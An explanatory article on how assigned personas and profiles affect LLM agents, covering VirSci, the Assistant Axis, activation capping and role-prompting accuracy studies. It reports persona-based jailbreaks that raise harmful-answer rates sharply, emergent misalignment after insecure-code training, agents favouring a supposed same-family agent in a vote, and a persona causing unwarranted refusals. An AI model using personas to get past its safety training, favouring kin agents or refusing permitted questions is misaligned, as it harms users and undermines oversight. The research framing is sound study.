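# How assigned profiles and identities shape the behaviour of AI agents in collaborative work

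## What is a persona-based agent, and what does its profile contain?

A persona-based agent is an AI agent whose developer has given it an identity, called its persona. The text describing that persona is the agent's profile. A profile may give only a job title, such as "data scientist", or it may describe a named immunologist with a career, a temperament and a list of former colleagues. Developers write profiles to divide a job among several agents, to simulate groups of people, and to give a commercial chatbot a recognisable character.

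A persona-based agent is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. On its own, the model can only produce text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does. A second program, the harness, makes this possible by sending text to the model and processing the reply. If the reply contains a request to search the web or run some code, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can repeat many times without human intervention.

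### How a profile reaches the model

The model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as a function, f(p) → a, where the model takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). For the next answer to take account of the last one, the harness has to send the earlier exchange again. The model's context is all the input it has when it produces an output, and it has a maximum size. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer writes and the user often never sees.

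In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that the user's own message can be a small part of the text a model receives. Anthropic also reports that it cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models. Developers choose how much standing text surrounds a model, and they keep revising it.

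A profile normally goes into the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives a one-sentence example: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." The model processes this as ordinary text, like the question that follows it. The sentence works by changing which continuations are more probable. If the harness leaves it out of the next call, the persona is gone, except for any traces in earlier replies.

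Developers can also train a persona into the model's parameters. *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), compares this with prompting. Training is highly effective, but developers have to repeat it for every new persona. Prompting needs no training, but it uses up space in the context. Prompting is the predominant approach, according to another survey, *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* by Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024).

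A model with no assigned profile still has a character, because training has given it the default persona of a helpful assistant. An experiment that compares "data scientist" with "no role" is therefore comparing a data scientist with this default persona.

### The parts of a profile

The shortest profiles are one line long, such as "You are a mathematician." Chen and colleagues, who give this example, note that such a line draws on the statistical stereotypes the model has learned about the group it names. Longer profiles typically add basic facts such as age, gender and career, then psychological traits, then social relationships. A person can write the profile or have another model generate it.

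A profile for an invented immunologist, Dr Ana Ruiz, could start with her name, which a model may associate with a gender and a part of the world. Her job title might be "senior immunologist", her expertise "vaccine design and T-cell memory", and her goal to develop a vaccine candidate that succeeds in its first trial. The profile could also list CV facts, such as a university, sixty papers, three thousand citations and two frequent co-authors. It might include personality traits, such as being blunt and cautious, and values, such as putting patient safety above speed.

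The parts of a profile differ in how much they direct the agent's work. A goal is an explicit instruction, and a trait such as "cautious" is close to an instruction to double-check, but a citation count gives the agent no guidance on how to design a vaccine.

Many profiles combine their parts into a short summary. It may address the agent in the second person ("You are a senior immunologist who…") or use the first person, as if the agent were describing itself ("I am…"). Both versions can contain the same facts, so a careful comparison of profiles must also hold the grammatical person constant.

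### Identity roles and capability roles

The word "role" has two meanings in this literature. An identity role only specifies who the agent is, while a capability role also gives it a procedure, a tool or information that the other agents lack. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent teams, uses "role capability" to mean an agent's competencies, the actions it can take and what it can observe, so a job title alone adds very little capability by that definition.

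In practice, one text often both describes an agent and defines its work. *MAC-AMP* (2026) presents a team of agents that designs antimicrobial peptides. Their profiles have four fields, adopted from the Virtual Lab, an earlier team of AI research agents. The title and expertise fields describe the agent, the goal field sets its success criteria, and the role field sets its responsibilities and decision authority.

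The nine roles in *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) are just as mixed. Agents with different roles answer the same multiple-choice questions. The Lawyer's prompt is little more than a description, emphasising law, politics and history. The Knowledgeable Expert's prompt gives a procedure, which is to pick out the key entities in the question and mark them with @ signs. If the Knowledgeable Expert did better than the Lawyer, nobody could tell from the scores whether the title or the @ signs caused the difference.

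An agent's permissions may be set in the text of its profile, in the software, or in both. A profile can include permission to approve purchases even though the software gives the agent no way to buy anything. Some frameworks, such as CrewAI, a widely used toolkit for building agent teams, attach tools to agents along with their roles. A "flight" agent in a travel-planning team, for example, comes with a search tool, so changing its role changes its tools as well as its self-description.

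*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) defines an agent as six separate components, a = (R, Y, P, S, T, f), where R is the role context, Y the objectives, P the planning mechanisms, S the stored knowledge, T the tools and f the function, here a language model, that turns observations into actions. A role that gives the agent only an identity changes only R.

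In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote machine-learning programs for five datasets, and the researchers scored the programs' predictions. Some agents got a professional label, some got the label and a request to plan first, some got a procedure based on how data scientists work, and some got a tool that reports what is in the dataset. Each condition also had a version without a label. The scores below are F1 scores for the four classification datasets. F1 combines precision and recall and is shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

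| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| "Data Scientist" label | 37.3 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Expert procedure, no label | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert procedure and label | 66.7 | 40.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Dataset tool, no label | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Dataset tool and label | 62.0 | 24.9 | 41.0 | 65.7 |

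The label alone had almost no effect. Agents labelled "Researcher", "Data Analyst" or "Engineer" scored within a point of one labelled "Data Scientist". The procedure produced large gains on three of the four datasets, and an agent with no label got most of those gains. The tool improved results on one dataset and worsened them on another, so extra information does not always help.

The details call for caution, partly because Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The perfect score on predicting Yelp star ratings also raises the possibility that a column in the data reveals the answer. Once the agents had the tool, their scores also differed by label. On the WiFi data, the "Researcher" scored 78.6 and the "Data Scientist" 62.0. Single runs cannot show whether this difference came from an interaction between identity and information or from chance. The study used 2026 models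 such as Claude Opus 5 in other tests, but it compared labels, procedures and tools only on GPT-4o-mini, so the results do not show whether a bare label has as little effect on newer models.

A label can leave an agent's work unchanged and still affect its other behaviour. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a group of twelve agents that were given false information in their prompts about which model family they belonged to. One agent, told that it was a "Gemma", voted for another supposed Gemma as leader and gave the shared label as its reason. Its answer to the science question stayed correct.

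Anthropic's advice on this point has changed. An older page of its documentation told developers to put the role in the system prompt and everything else, including task instructions, in the user's turn, which would at least keep identity separate from procedure. That page also said a role would improve accuracy in work such as legal analysis, whereas the current passage on roles mentions only behaviour and tone.

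### A scientist's profile in VirSci

CV facts are the most purely descriptive part of a profile, and few systems have used them as thoroughly as VirSci (short for Virtual Scientists). Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, built it to imitate the way a research team arrives at a new idea. They took the records of real researchers, 156 from a computer science database and 3,169 from a larger one that spans many fields, replaced the names with numbers, and turned each record into an agent. The published example is a complete system prompt, written in the second person, with six fields:

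- Name: Scientist0.
- Role: leader of a group of scientists, who must guide the team to an innovative idea and write it up as an abstract.
- Affiliation: the Naval Research Laboratory, the College of William and Mary, and George Mason University.
- Research interests: ten topics, among them data mining, access control, attack graphs and data security.
- Citation record: 372 papers and 4,230 citations.
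- Past collaborators: Scientist78 and Scientist105.

Only the second field tells the agent what to do. The other five are identity.

A VirSci run starts when the leader recruits a team. Ordinary code, not the language model, draws the candidates at random. If A(i, j) is the number of times scientists i and j have worked together, plus one, then the chance that leader i invites j is A(i, j) divided by the sum of A(i, k) over all scientks k. Adding one makes it possible for the leader to invite scientists they have never worked with. Past collaborations are also listed in each scientist's profile, but deleting them there would not change this calculation, so they would still affect who is invited.

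Each invited agent reads the leader's profile and accepts or declines. In the published example Scientist127 accepts, and mentions the 372 papers and 4,230 citations as signs of credibility. Scientist104 declines. It cites a poor fit between their research interests, and then compares its own 408 papers and 11,765 citations with the leader's smaller figures. (The invitation itself contains a slip. The software had put the leader's profile into the third person but missed a few words, so the invited agents read that "you have 4230 citations". Both attributed the citations to the leader anyway.)

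Once the team is complete, it discusses a topic, proposes ideas with the help of a database of past papers, votes for the most novel idea and revises an abstract in turns. Su and colleagues compared the results with those of HypoGen, which uses several agents, and the AI Scientist, which uses one. Ten doctoral students in computer science rated the abstracts out of ten without knowing which system had written them. With GPT-4o, VirSci scored 5.24 for novelty, the AI Scientist 4.94 and HypoGen 4.78. VirSci also came first with two Llama 3.1 models, but its lead was modest with all three models.

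Most of the other experiments used the smallest of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, and an automatic score that rises when an abstract differs from earlier papers and resembles later ones, especially highly cited ones. The score had a useful but loose correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of 200 abstracts. Teams of eight with five rounds of discussion scored highest, as did teams in which about half the members had not worked together before.

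None of this shows that the CV facts helped, because Su and colleagues report no run that removed the agents' affiliations, paper counts or citation counts and kept everything else the same. They did remove several other components. Without the paper database, the score on the multi-field dataset fell from 4.65 to 2.41. Without the option of consulting scientists outside the team, an eight-member team's score on the computer science data fell from 4.23 to 4.12. The closest experiments to the missing test, on new partners and mixed research topics, change who is on the team rather than what each agent's profile contains.

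The reasons that Scientist127 and Scientist104 gave are at most weak evidence that the counts affected their choices. A number can appear in a model's explanation just because it was in the input, and the model could have made the same choice without it. Sending the same invitations again with the counts left blank would test this.

### What people use personas for

VirSci combines two distinct uses of personas, because it copies real scientists but aims to produce better ideas. The first use is to divide work. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems from 2023 that Tseng and colleagues describe, each simulate a software company with managers, engineers and testers. ChatDev takes a project through designing, coding, testing and documenting, and MetaGPT makes its agents hand over structured documents instead of free text. Such a team succeeds if the software works, even if its agents don't sound like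 real engineers or testers.

An agent that simulates a person should behave like that person. One that stands in for a cautious shopper should be cautious, and the simulation fails if it always finds the optimal purchase. The third use is to give a product a character, which should be the same every time a customer meets it. Anthropic has advised developers to describe the character's personality, background and quirks in detail, and to list common situations with the responses they expect. A result from one of these uses does not carry over to another without further evidence. For example, a profile that makes an agent a convincing pensioner in a simulated town may not improve its work on a bug report.

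All three concern the model's persona. Tseng and colleagues distinguish this from personalization, where the persona is the user's and the system adapts its answers to that person's history and tastes.

The term comes from research on dialogue systems, which used personas before the present generation of chatbots. CoBERT, for example, was a 2020 system for persona-based empathetic conversation. In 2023 Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 "generative agents", each with a persona and a growing record of its experiences. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that after a user introduced the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the agents passed on invitations and several turned up at the right time. Later simulators ran up to a million agents. The software teams also date from 2023, and VirSci followed in 2024. By 2026 coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor could hand parts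 of a job to sub-agents that developers define. By then, research teams like the one in MAC-AMP had standing professional profiles, and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people reach through their messaging apps, kept its identity in editable files.

Three questions recur across all this work: whether the profile changes behaviour, whether the change is useful, and whether it lasts. For Scientist104, the first question is whether it would still have declined if nobody had told it about its 11,765 citations. A change may not be useful, because an agent can adopt an immunologist's vocabulary and still make the same mistakes about immunology. VirSci's teams talked for only a few rounds at each stage, but an agent that works for hours builds up a context in which the profile is a few lines among thousands of tool results and messages. By then, the harness may also have replaced much of the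 early session with a summary.

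## How can a description of who the agent is change what it does?

A profile can make some continuations more probable than others because what comes next in a text depends on who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces the process from pre-training, the first stage of training, to the finished assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. Many of these documents contain people who want things, know things and make mistakes, so the model has to learn what different kinds of people tend to say and do. In one example, a base model (one that has had only pre-training) completes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation has to fit what David wants and what Linda does not know.

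A profile relies on the same ability. After "You are Dr Ana Ruiz, a blunt and cautious immunologist", text that resembles the writing of blunt, cautious immunologists becomes more probable. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token joins the context, so an opening in Ruiz's voice makes it more likely that the next sentence will be in her voice too. The profile also affects the agent's actions, because they start as written requests to the harness. If cautious scientists in the training data often repeat a test, a request to repeat the test becomes more probable. A profile that names the action should have this effect more directly than one that names only a profession.

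A name alone can sometimes change what a model does. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. When later instructed to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German.

### Why the assistant is the usual character

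After pre-training, a model can continue a conversation as almost anyone. In 2021 Askell and colleagues made a base model act as a rudimentary assistant just by starting its context with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful. Post-training makes such a prompt unnecessary. Developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce replies that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already produce.

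Their best evidence comes from odd side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to say they wanted to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but security holes suggest a malicious programmer when nobody asked for them and an obedient one when somebody did. If training had only changed the models' coding habits, the wording of the request should have made little difference.

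An assigned persona therefore has to compete with a character that is already in place.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and compare where the points fall when the model plays different characters.

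The study used 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the researchers asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the responses by whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still identifying as an AI, or not taken it on at all. The researchers discarded the last group and averaged the activations at a middle layer of the network over all the tokens in the remaining responses. Each role was then represented by a single point, or by two if the model had produced enough of both full and partial role-play. They collected another 1,200 responses from the default assistant, with neutral system prompts or none.

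A principal component analysis then found the directions along which these points varied most. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined a more direct measure by subtraction:

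v = (mean activations as the assistant) − (mean activations across fully played roles)

This direction, v, is the Assistant Axis. Projecting a response's activations onto it gives one number, which is high when they resemble the assistant's and low when they resemble the other characters'. That number leaves out a lot, because even all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. The rest probably reflects the responses' topics and phrasing.

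To test whether the axis controls a model's character or only correlates with it, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations along it while the models were writing. They used 50 roles that resemble the assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. Without a push, the models typically accepted the role but still identified as an AI. When Qwen was given the debugger role and asked its name, it gave its real name and developer. With a push away from the assistant, it called itself "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer" and claimed over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, it wrote about praying to the god of the code. All three models took on new identities more often as the push increased, though Gemma's were rarely human.

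Many one-line professional profiles, then, give the assistant a job without replacing it with a different character. This may partly explain why the "Data Scientist" label changed so little in the experiment by Orogat and colleagues. Outside researchers cannot check this because the experiment used GPT-4o-mini, whose parameters OpenAI has not published.

Other profiles have a large effect. Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, taken from a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when given the question alone, and 65% to 89% of the time when also given a persona, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence. Pushing the models towards the assistant's end of the axis significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, mostly because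 the models steered their answers towards something harmless rather than refusing. These personas include aims and values as well as an identity, so the experiment does not show what the identity alone would do.

### How conversations move along the axis

A conversation can also move a model along the axis when nobody has assigned it a persona. Lu and colleagues had three other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) play the user, in separate runs, in conversations about coding, writing, therapy-like topics and the philosophy of AI. For each domain, they created five users and generated 20 topics per user, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under study had no system prompt, so any drift was away from the default assistant.

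In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. A long coding session, with its tool results and summaries, exposes an agent to much more than fifteen turns of chat about code.

The word "drift" suggests a slow slide, but most of the movement followed the latest message. Lu and colleagues converted some 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the next response would land. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant.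 Emotional disclosures, and demands that the model describe its inner experience, moved it away. (The messages themselves depended on what had come before, so the history still mattered indirectly.)

This does little to support the idea that a conversation gradually weakens a lasting self. The projection describes the activations during one response, and only the text carries over to the next.

Assigned personas can fade in the same way. One test conversation began by telling Qwen to be a broker of inside information for traders, and its projection started far from the assistant. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection further, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it until Qwen was back in the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. A persona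 assigned for work could fade too, because agents mostly receive bounded, practical requests.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the assistant predicts bad behaviour. They combined each of the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the projection in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Responses near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther away, the rate of harmful answers depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally distant from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection therefore cannot explain a given action by itself, because it does not show which other character the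 model has moved towards.

### Holding a model near the assistant

If low projections carry a risk, a developer could stop them from getting too low. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. It changes the activations h at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. A projection of 8 is above the limit, so the minimum in the formula is zero and nothing changes. A projection of 3 is two short, so the formula adds two units of v, raising it to 5. The formula leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

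The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in their original collection of responses, close to the assistant's average. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%.

Capping caused a negligible loss of capability on the four benchmarks the researchers used, which cover instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. But the researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best one, apparently using the same tests to choose it and to evaluate it, so the trade-off may look a little better than it would on new tasks. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

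They also replayed the user messages from several disturbing conversations. In one, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the two of them were uncovering a new kind of mind, even as the user mentioned worried relatives. The capped Qwen answered more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion.

None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model keeps to its persona. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker and turned the questions towards legal alternatives, which is encouraging, but this is only one conversation. A cap that keeps activations close to the assistant's could also weaken a harmless persona, such as a grumpy museum guide, so developers who want both safety and a distinctive character would have to test for this.

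The researchers tested none of the frontier models of the time, and no model with reasoning switched on (they disabled Qwen's thinking mode). The method requires access to a model's activations, so only the companies that run the leading closed models of 2026 can check whether those models have a similar axis.

### What a model adds to a short profile

The model invented Alex Carter's name and career, which the prompt had not supplied. A short profile leaves out nearly everything about a person, and the model fills in details as they become relevant, based on what its training has made probable.

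Names are the easiest of these details to count. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked nine Claude models, ten GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent experts, with 30 prompts of each type per model. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, named its lone expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of responses, and Gemini used Aris Thorne in 93%. The most common name from the GPT models was Elara Voss, which reached 23%. Elena Vasquez is less common in newer Claude models, appearing in 6% of Sonnet 4.6's responses and 10% of Opus 4.7's, which is only two or three responses out of 30. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but a change in the training data could also explain it.

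They also argue that the names come in sets, such as Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. When the prompt asked for a pair, Sonnet 4 used her name in 60% of responses, his in 30% and both in 23%. If the names were chosen independently, both would appear in about 18% of responses, so the evidence from this model is weak. The evidence from Opus 4 is stronger, because both names appeared in 20% of responses when independent choices would give 10%.

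A team of agents can lose variety when a developer asks one model to write all their profiles. Profiles for several scientists, for example, may share the same few names and whatever the model associates with those names. Such invented experts also appear on the web. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on the research repository Zenodo that were attributed to journals that do not exist, and Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author.

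Models also fill in gender when a profile leaves it open. In *Identity by Design* (2025), Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues studied a system in which one agent, the Psychologist, writes the profiles of all the others, including a project manager and a set of experts. They made the Psychologist male, female or non-binary, or left its gender open, and generated 42,045 profiles with 13 models. GPT-4o-mini judged the gender of each profile. The table gives the percentage of profiles it classified as female for six of the models. These percentages include the Psychologist's own profile.

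| Model | Gender left open | Female Psychologist | Male Psychologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75 | 73 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 27 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 25 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 74 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 86 | 40 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 50 | 50 | 62 |

When no gender was specified, the profiles skewed female overall, but two successive Claude models skewed in opposite directions, so a stereotype found in one model may not hold for its successor. Sonnet 4 and Gemma tended to give the other agents the opposite gender to the Psychologist's. This might explain why Sonnet 4's profiles in the first column are mostly male. Across all models, 72% of Psychologists were female when their gender was unspecified, and if Sonnet 4 also made the Psychologist female, it may have made the other agents male.

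The profile template also affected tone. Automatic sentiment scoring classified 79% of profiles based on the Big Five personality traits as positive, compared with 36% of those based on a theory of cognitive load. Rampazzo and colleagues measured only the text of the profiles, so their results show that a generated profile can contain assumptions its developer never chose, but not that those assumptions affect how agents behave.

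### The assistant's own gaps

The default assistant may have begun as a short profile too. In the essay *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that developers asked models to predict a character that did not yet exist. The pre-training data contained no AI assistants of this kind, and a few adjectives such as "helpful" and "harmless" left most of the character's personality undefined. In the discussion under the essay, nostalgebraist adds that most of the assistant's noticeable qualities come either from people's early, perhaps thoughtless choices or from models filling in what nobody had specified. Later models then learn from what people have written about earlier ones.

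A reader who replied to *the void* compares this to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer knows the climate of its planet and some of its typical remarks, but doesn't know what the alien would say about its favourite video game, so has to invent an answer and build on it.

Some of the activation evidence fits this argument. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from post-trained models and used it to steer base models, which had not been trained as assistants. The steered models completed the phrase "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. The assistant therefore seems to be built partly from kinds of people already in the training data. Its character also differs between developers. The traits closest to the default were "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" in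 Qwen, and "strategic" and "patient" in Llama. Some human details have survived even where they make no sense, as in Marks and colleagues' example of a Claude model that was running a vending business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

The assistant's position in the persona space is harder to interpret. It is at the extreme of the first component but between a quarter and halfway along the range on the next nine, which could mean that the character is vague in those respects or that it is definite and moderate. The position is an average over 1,200 responses, so it could reflect either one steady character or a mixture of several.

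The main objection to nostalgebraist, made by the commenter evhub, is that post-training applies so much pressure that it overrides whatever the model learned about AI characters earlier. Another commenter answers that many different characters would behave identically during post-training, and that the earlier data may determine which of them the model ends up with.

The axis cannot settle this, since finding parts of the assistant character in a base model does not show how much post-training has added. One result from Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training changes more than the assistant character, because it also affects how the model writes the user's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether to give the assistant a harmless probability problem or a request to help poison a water supply. The model completed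 the message with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, its base model chose the two outcomes about equally often.

Developers' default assistants differ, which makes it hard to compare the effects of profiles across models. A run with no persona measures Gemma's assistant in one study and Llama's in another, so the same profile could appear to have a large effect on one model and none on the other just because the second model's default was already closer to the profile.

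## Does an expert profile make an agent more accurate?

By mid-2023, ChatGPT users were sharing prompts that began "Act as a…", and researchers had started to report that such roles improved a model's answers. *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 describe the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. For a question about atoms, the expert was a physicist specialising in atomic structure. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers and rated the expert answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one better in 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words instead of 108. The study did not measure how often the answers were correct. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) describes a later test of the method's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. The average gain was 1%, which could easily be due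 to chance (p = 0.21).

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a role and a reply in which it accepted that role. ChatGPT was then more accurate than with the plain question on 10 of 12 benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. The three largest gains came on the three tasks where ChatGPT did not otherwise write out its reasoning, and Kong and colleagues conclude that the role triggered step-by-step work. In one of these tasks, the role was a coin that always knows which side is up, so professional expertise can't have caused that gain. A model that already reasons step by step has less to gain from such a prompt.

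A role can also make a model less accurate. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, assigned 19 social identities to ChatGPT-3.5 and tested each on 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. The model answered no when asked directly whether physical disability affects mathematical ability, but it scored 33% lower, in relative terms, as "a physically-disabled person" than as an able-bodied one. It declined to answer in 58% of its errors under this persona. The rest were ordinary mistakes, which are harder for a user to trace to the persona. With about 80% of the identities, ChatGPT-3.5 did significantly worse than it did as "a human" on at least one dataset. The figure was 42% for GPT-4 Turbo, the least affected of the four models tested. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions had little effect.

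In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, including occupations, on 2,410 factual questions with open models from four families. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with having no role, and some reduced it. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy a lot, but some of that gain could be due to chance, since 162 slightly different prompts give a model 162 chances to answer correctly. Methods for choosing the role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

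Roles change results more than ordinary rewording does, though. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. For every model and dataset, results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases.

### Experts, names and favourite colours

These studies mostly asked whether a persona changes accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) also asked what effect a persona should have. They argue that a model given the persona of an expert in the subject should do at least as well as it does with no persona, that persona details unrelated to the task should not affect accuracy, and that relevant attributes such as education should change accuracy in the expected direction.

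Each requirement has its own measure. If M(p, T) is the accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) the accuracy with no persona, then the advantage of the persona is

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

An expert persona's advantage over no persona should be zero or more. To measure robustness to irrelevant details, the researchers took the lowest advantage in a group of personas, such as twelve that differ only in name. A model that scores 70% with no persona and between 66% and 71% with the twelve names gets a robustness score of −4 points. For education and specialisation, they ranked the personas by accuracy and compared that ranking with the expected one using Kendall's τ. This is 1 when the two rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other and near 0 when they are unrelated.

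The experiment tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Some expert profiles were fixed, such as "expert in biology". Gemma 2 27B wrote others to fit each question at three levels of specificity, for example history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

Expert profiles improved accuracy or did not change it significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best when given profiles of moderately specialised experts, with significant gains in 37% of tasks and no significant losses. Gemma 2 27B became less accurate in 22% of tasks and more accurate in 11% when given profiles of the most specialised experts.

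Irrelevant details were a bigger problem. Even when the profile was only "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", the robustness score differed significantly from zero in 14% to 59% of tasks. Most of the significant effects were losses, the largest almost 30 percentage points. The score somewhat exaggerates the danger because it uses the worst result, and one of twelve names has to come last even if names have no effect. But names and colours also significantly lowered accuracy in a regression across all the results. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

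The persona's education and specialisation had inconsistent effects on accuracy. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with education in 51% to 88% of tasks, but the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship. Specialisation made no significant difference in 74% to 88% of tasks. On average, each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points to accuracy, and each step up in specialisation added 0.8. The graduate-level persona did worse than expected from its place at the top of the education scale.

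This is discouraging for anyone who wants to give an agent a full CV. The name of Dr Ana Ruiz, the invented immunologist, has no bearing on how T cells behave, and her doctorate might add less than a point. Her citation count is harder to classify, since a model could treat it as a sign of skill. Each persona in the experiment had only one attribute, so the results don't show whether a page of such facts would add up, cancel out or fade beside the line about vaccine design. Still, the likely benefit is small and the worst losses are large, which is a good reason to leave out facts that do not direct the work, or at least to test the profile without them. (How her teammates respond to the CV is a separate question.)

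Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models that attributes unrelated to the task should not affect their answers. In another version, the models first answered without a persona and then revised their answers in character. Both methods made the two largest models more robust and the smaller ones less accurate.

### Recall, style and refusals

Expert profiles have generally not improved accuracy on harder questions. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, tested six models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Profiles of experts in the relevant field had no significant effect, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and profiles of experts in other fields made only marginal differences. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, generally lowered accuracy. A profile can lead a model to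 use less of its knowledge, but calling the model a "physics expert" does not add to its knowledge of physics.

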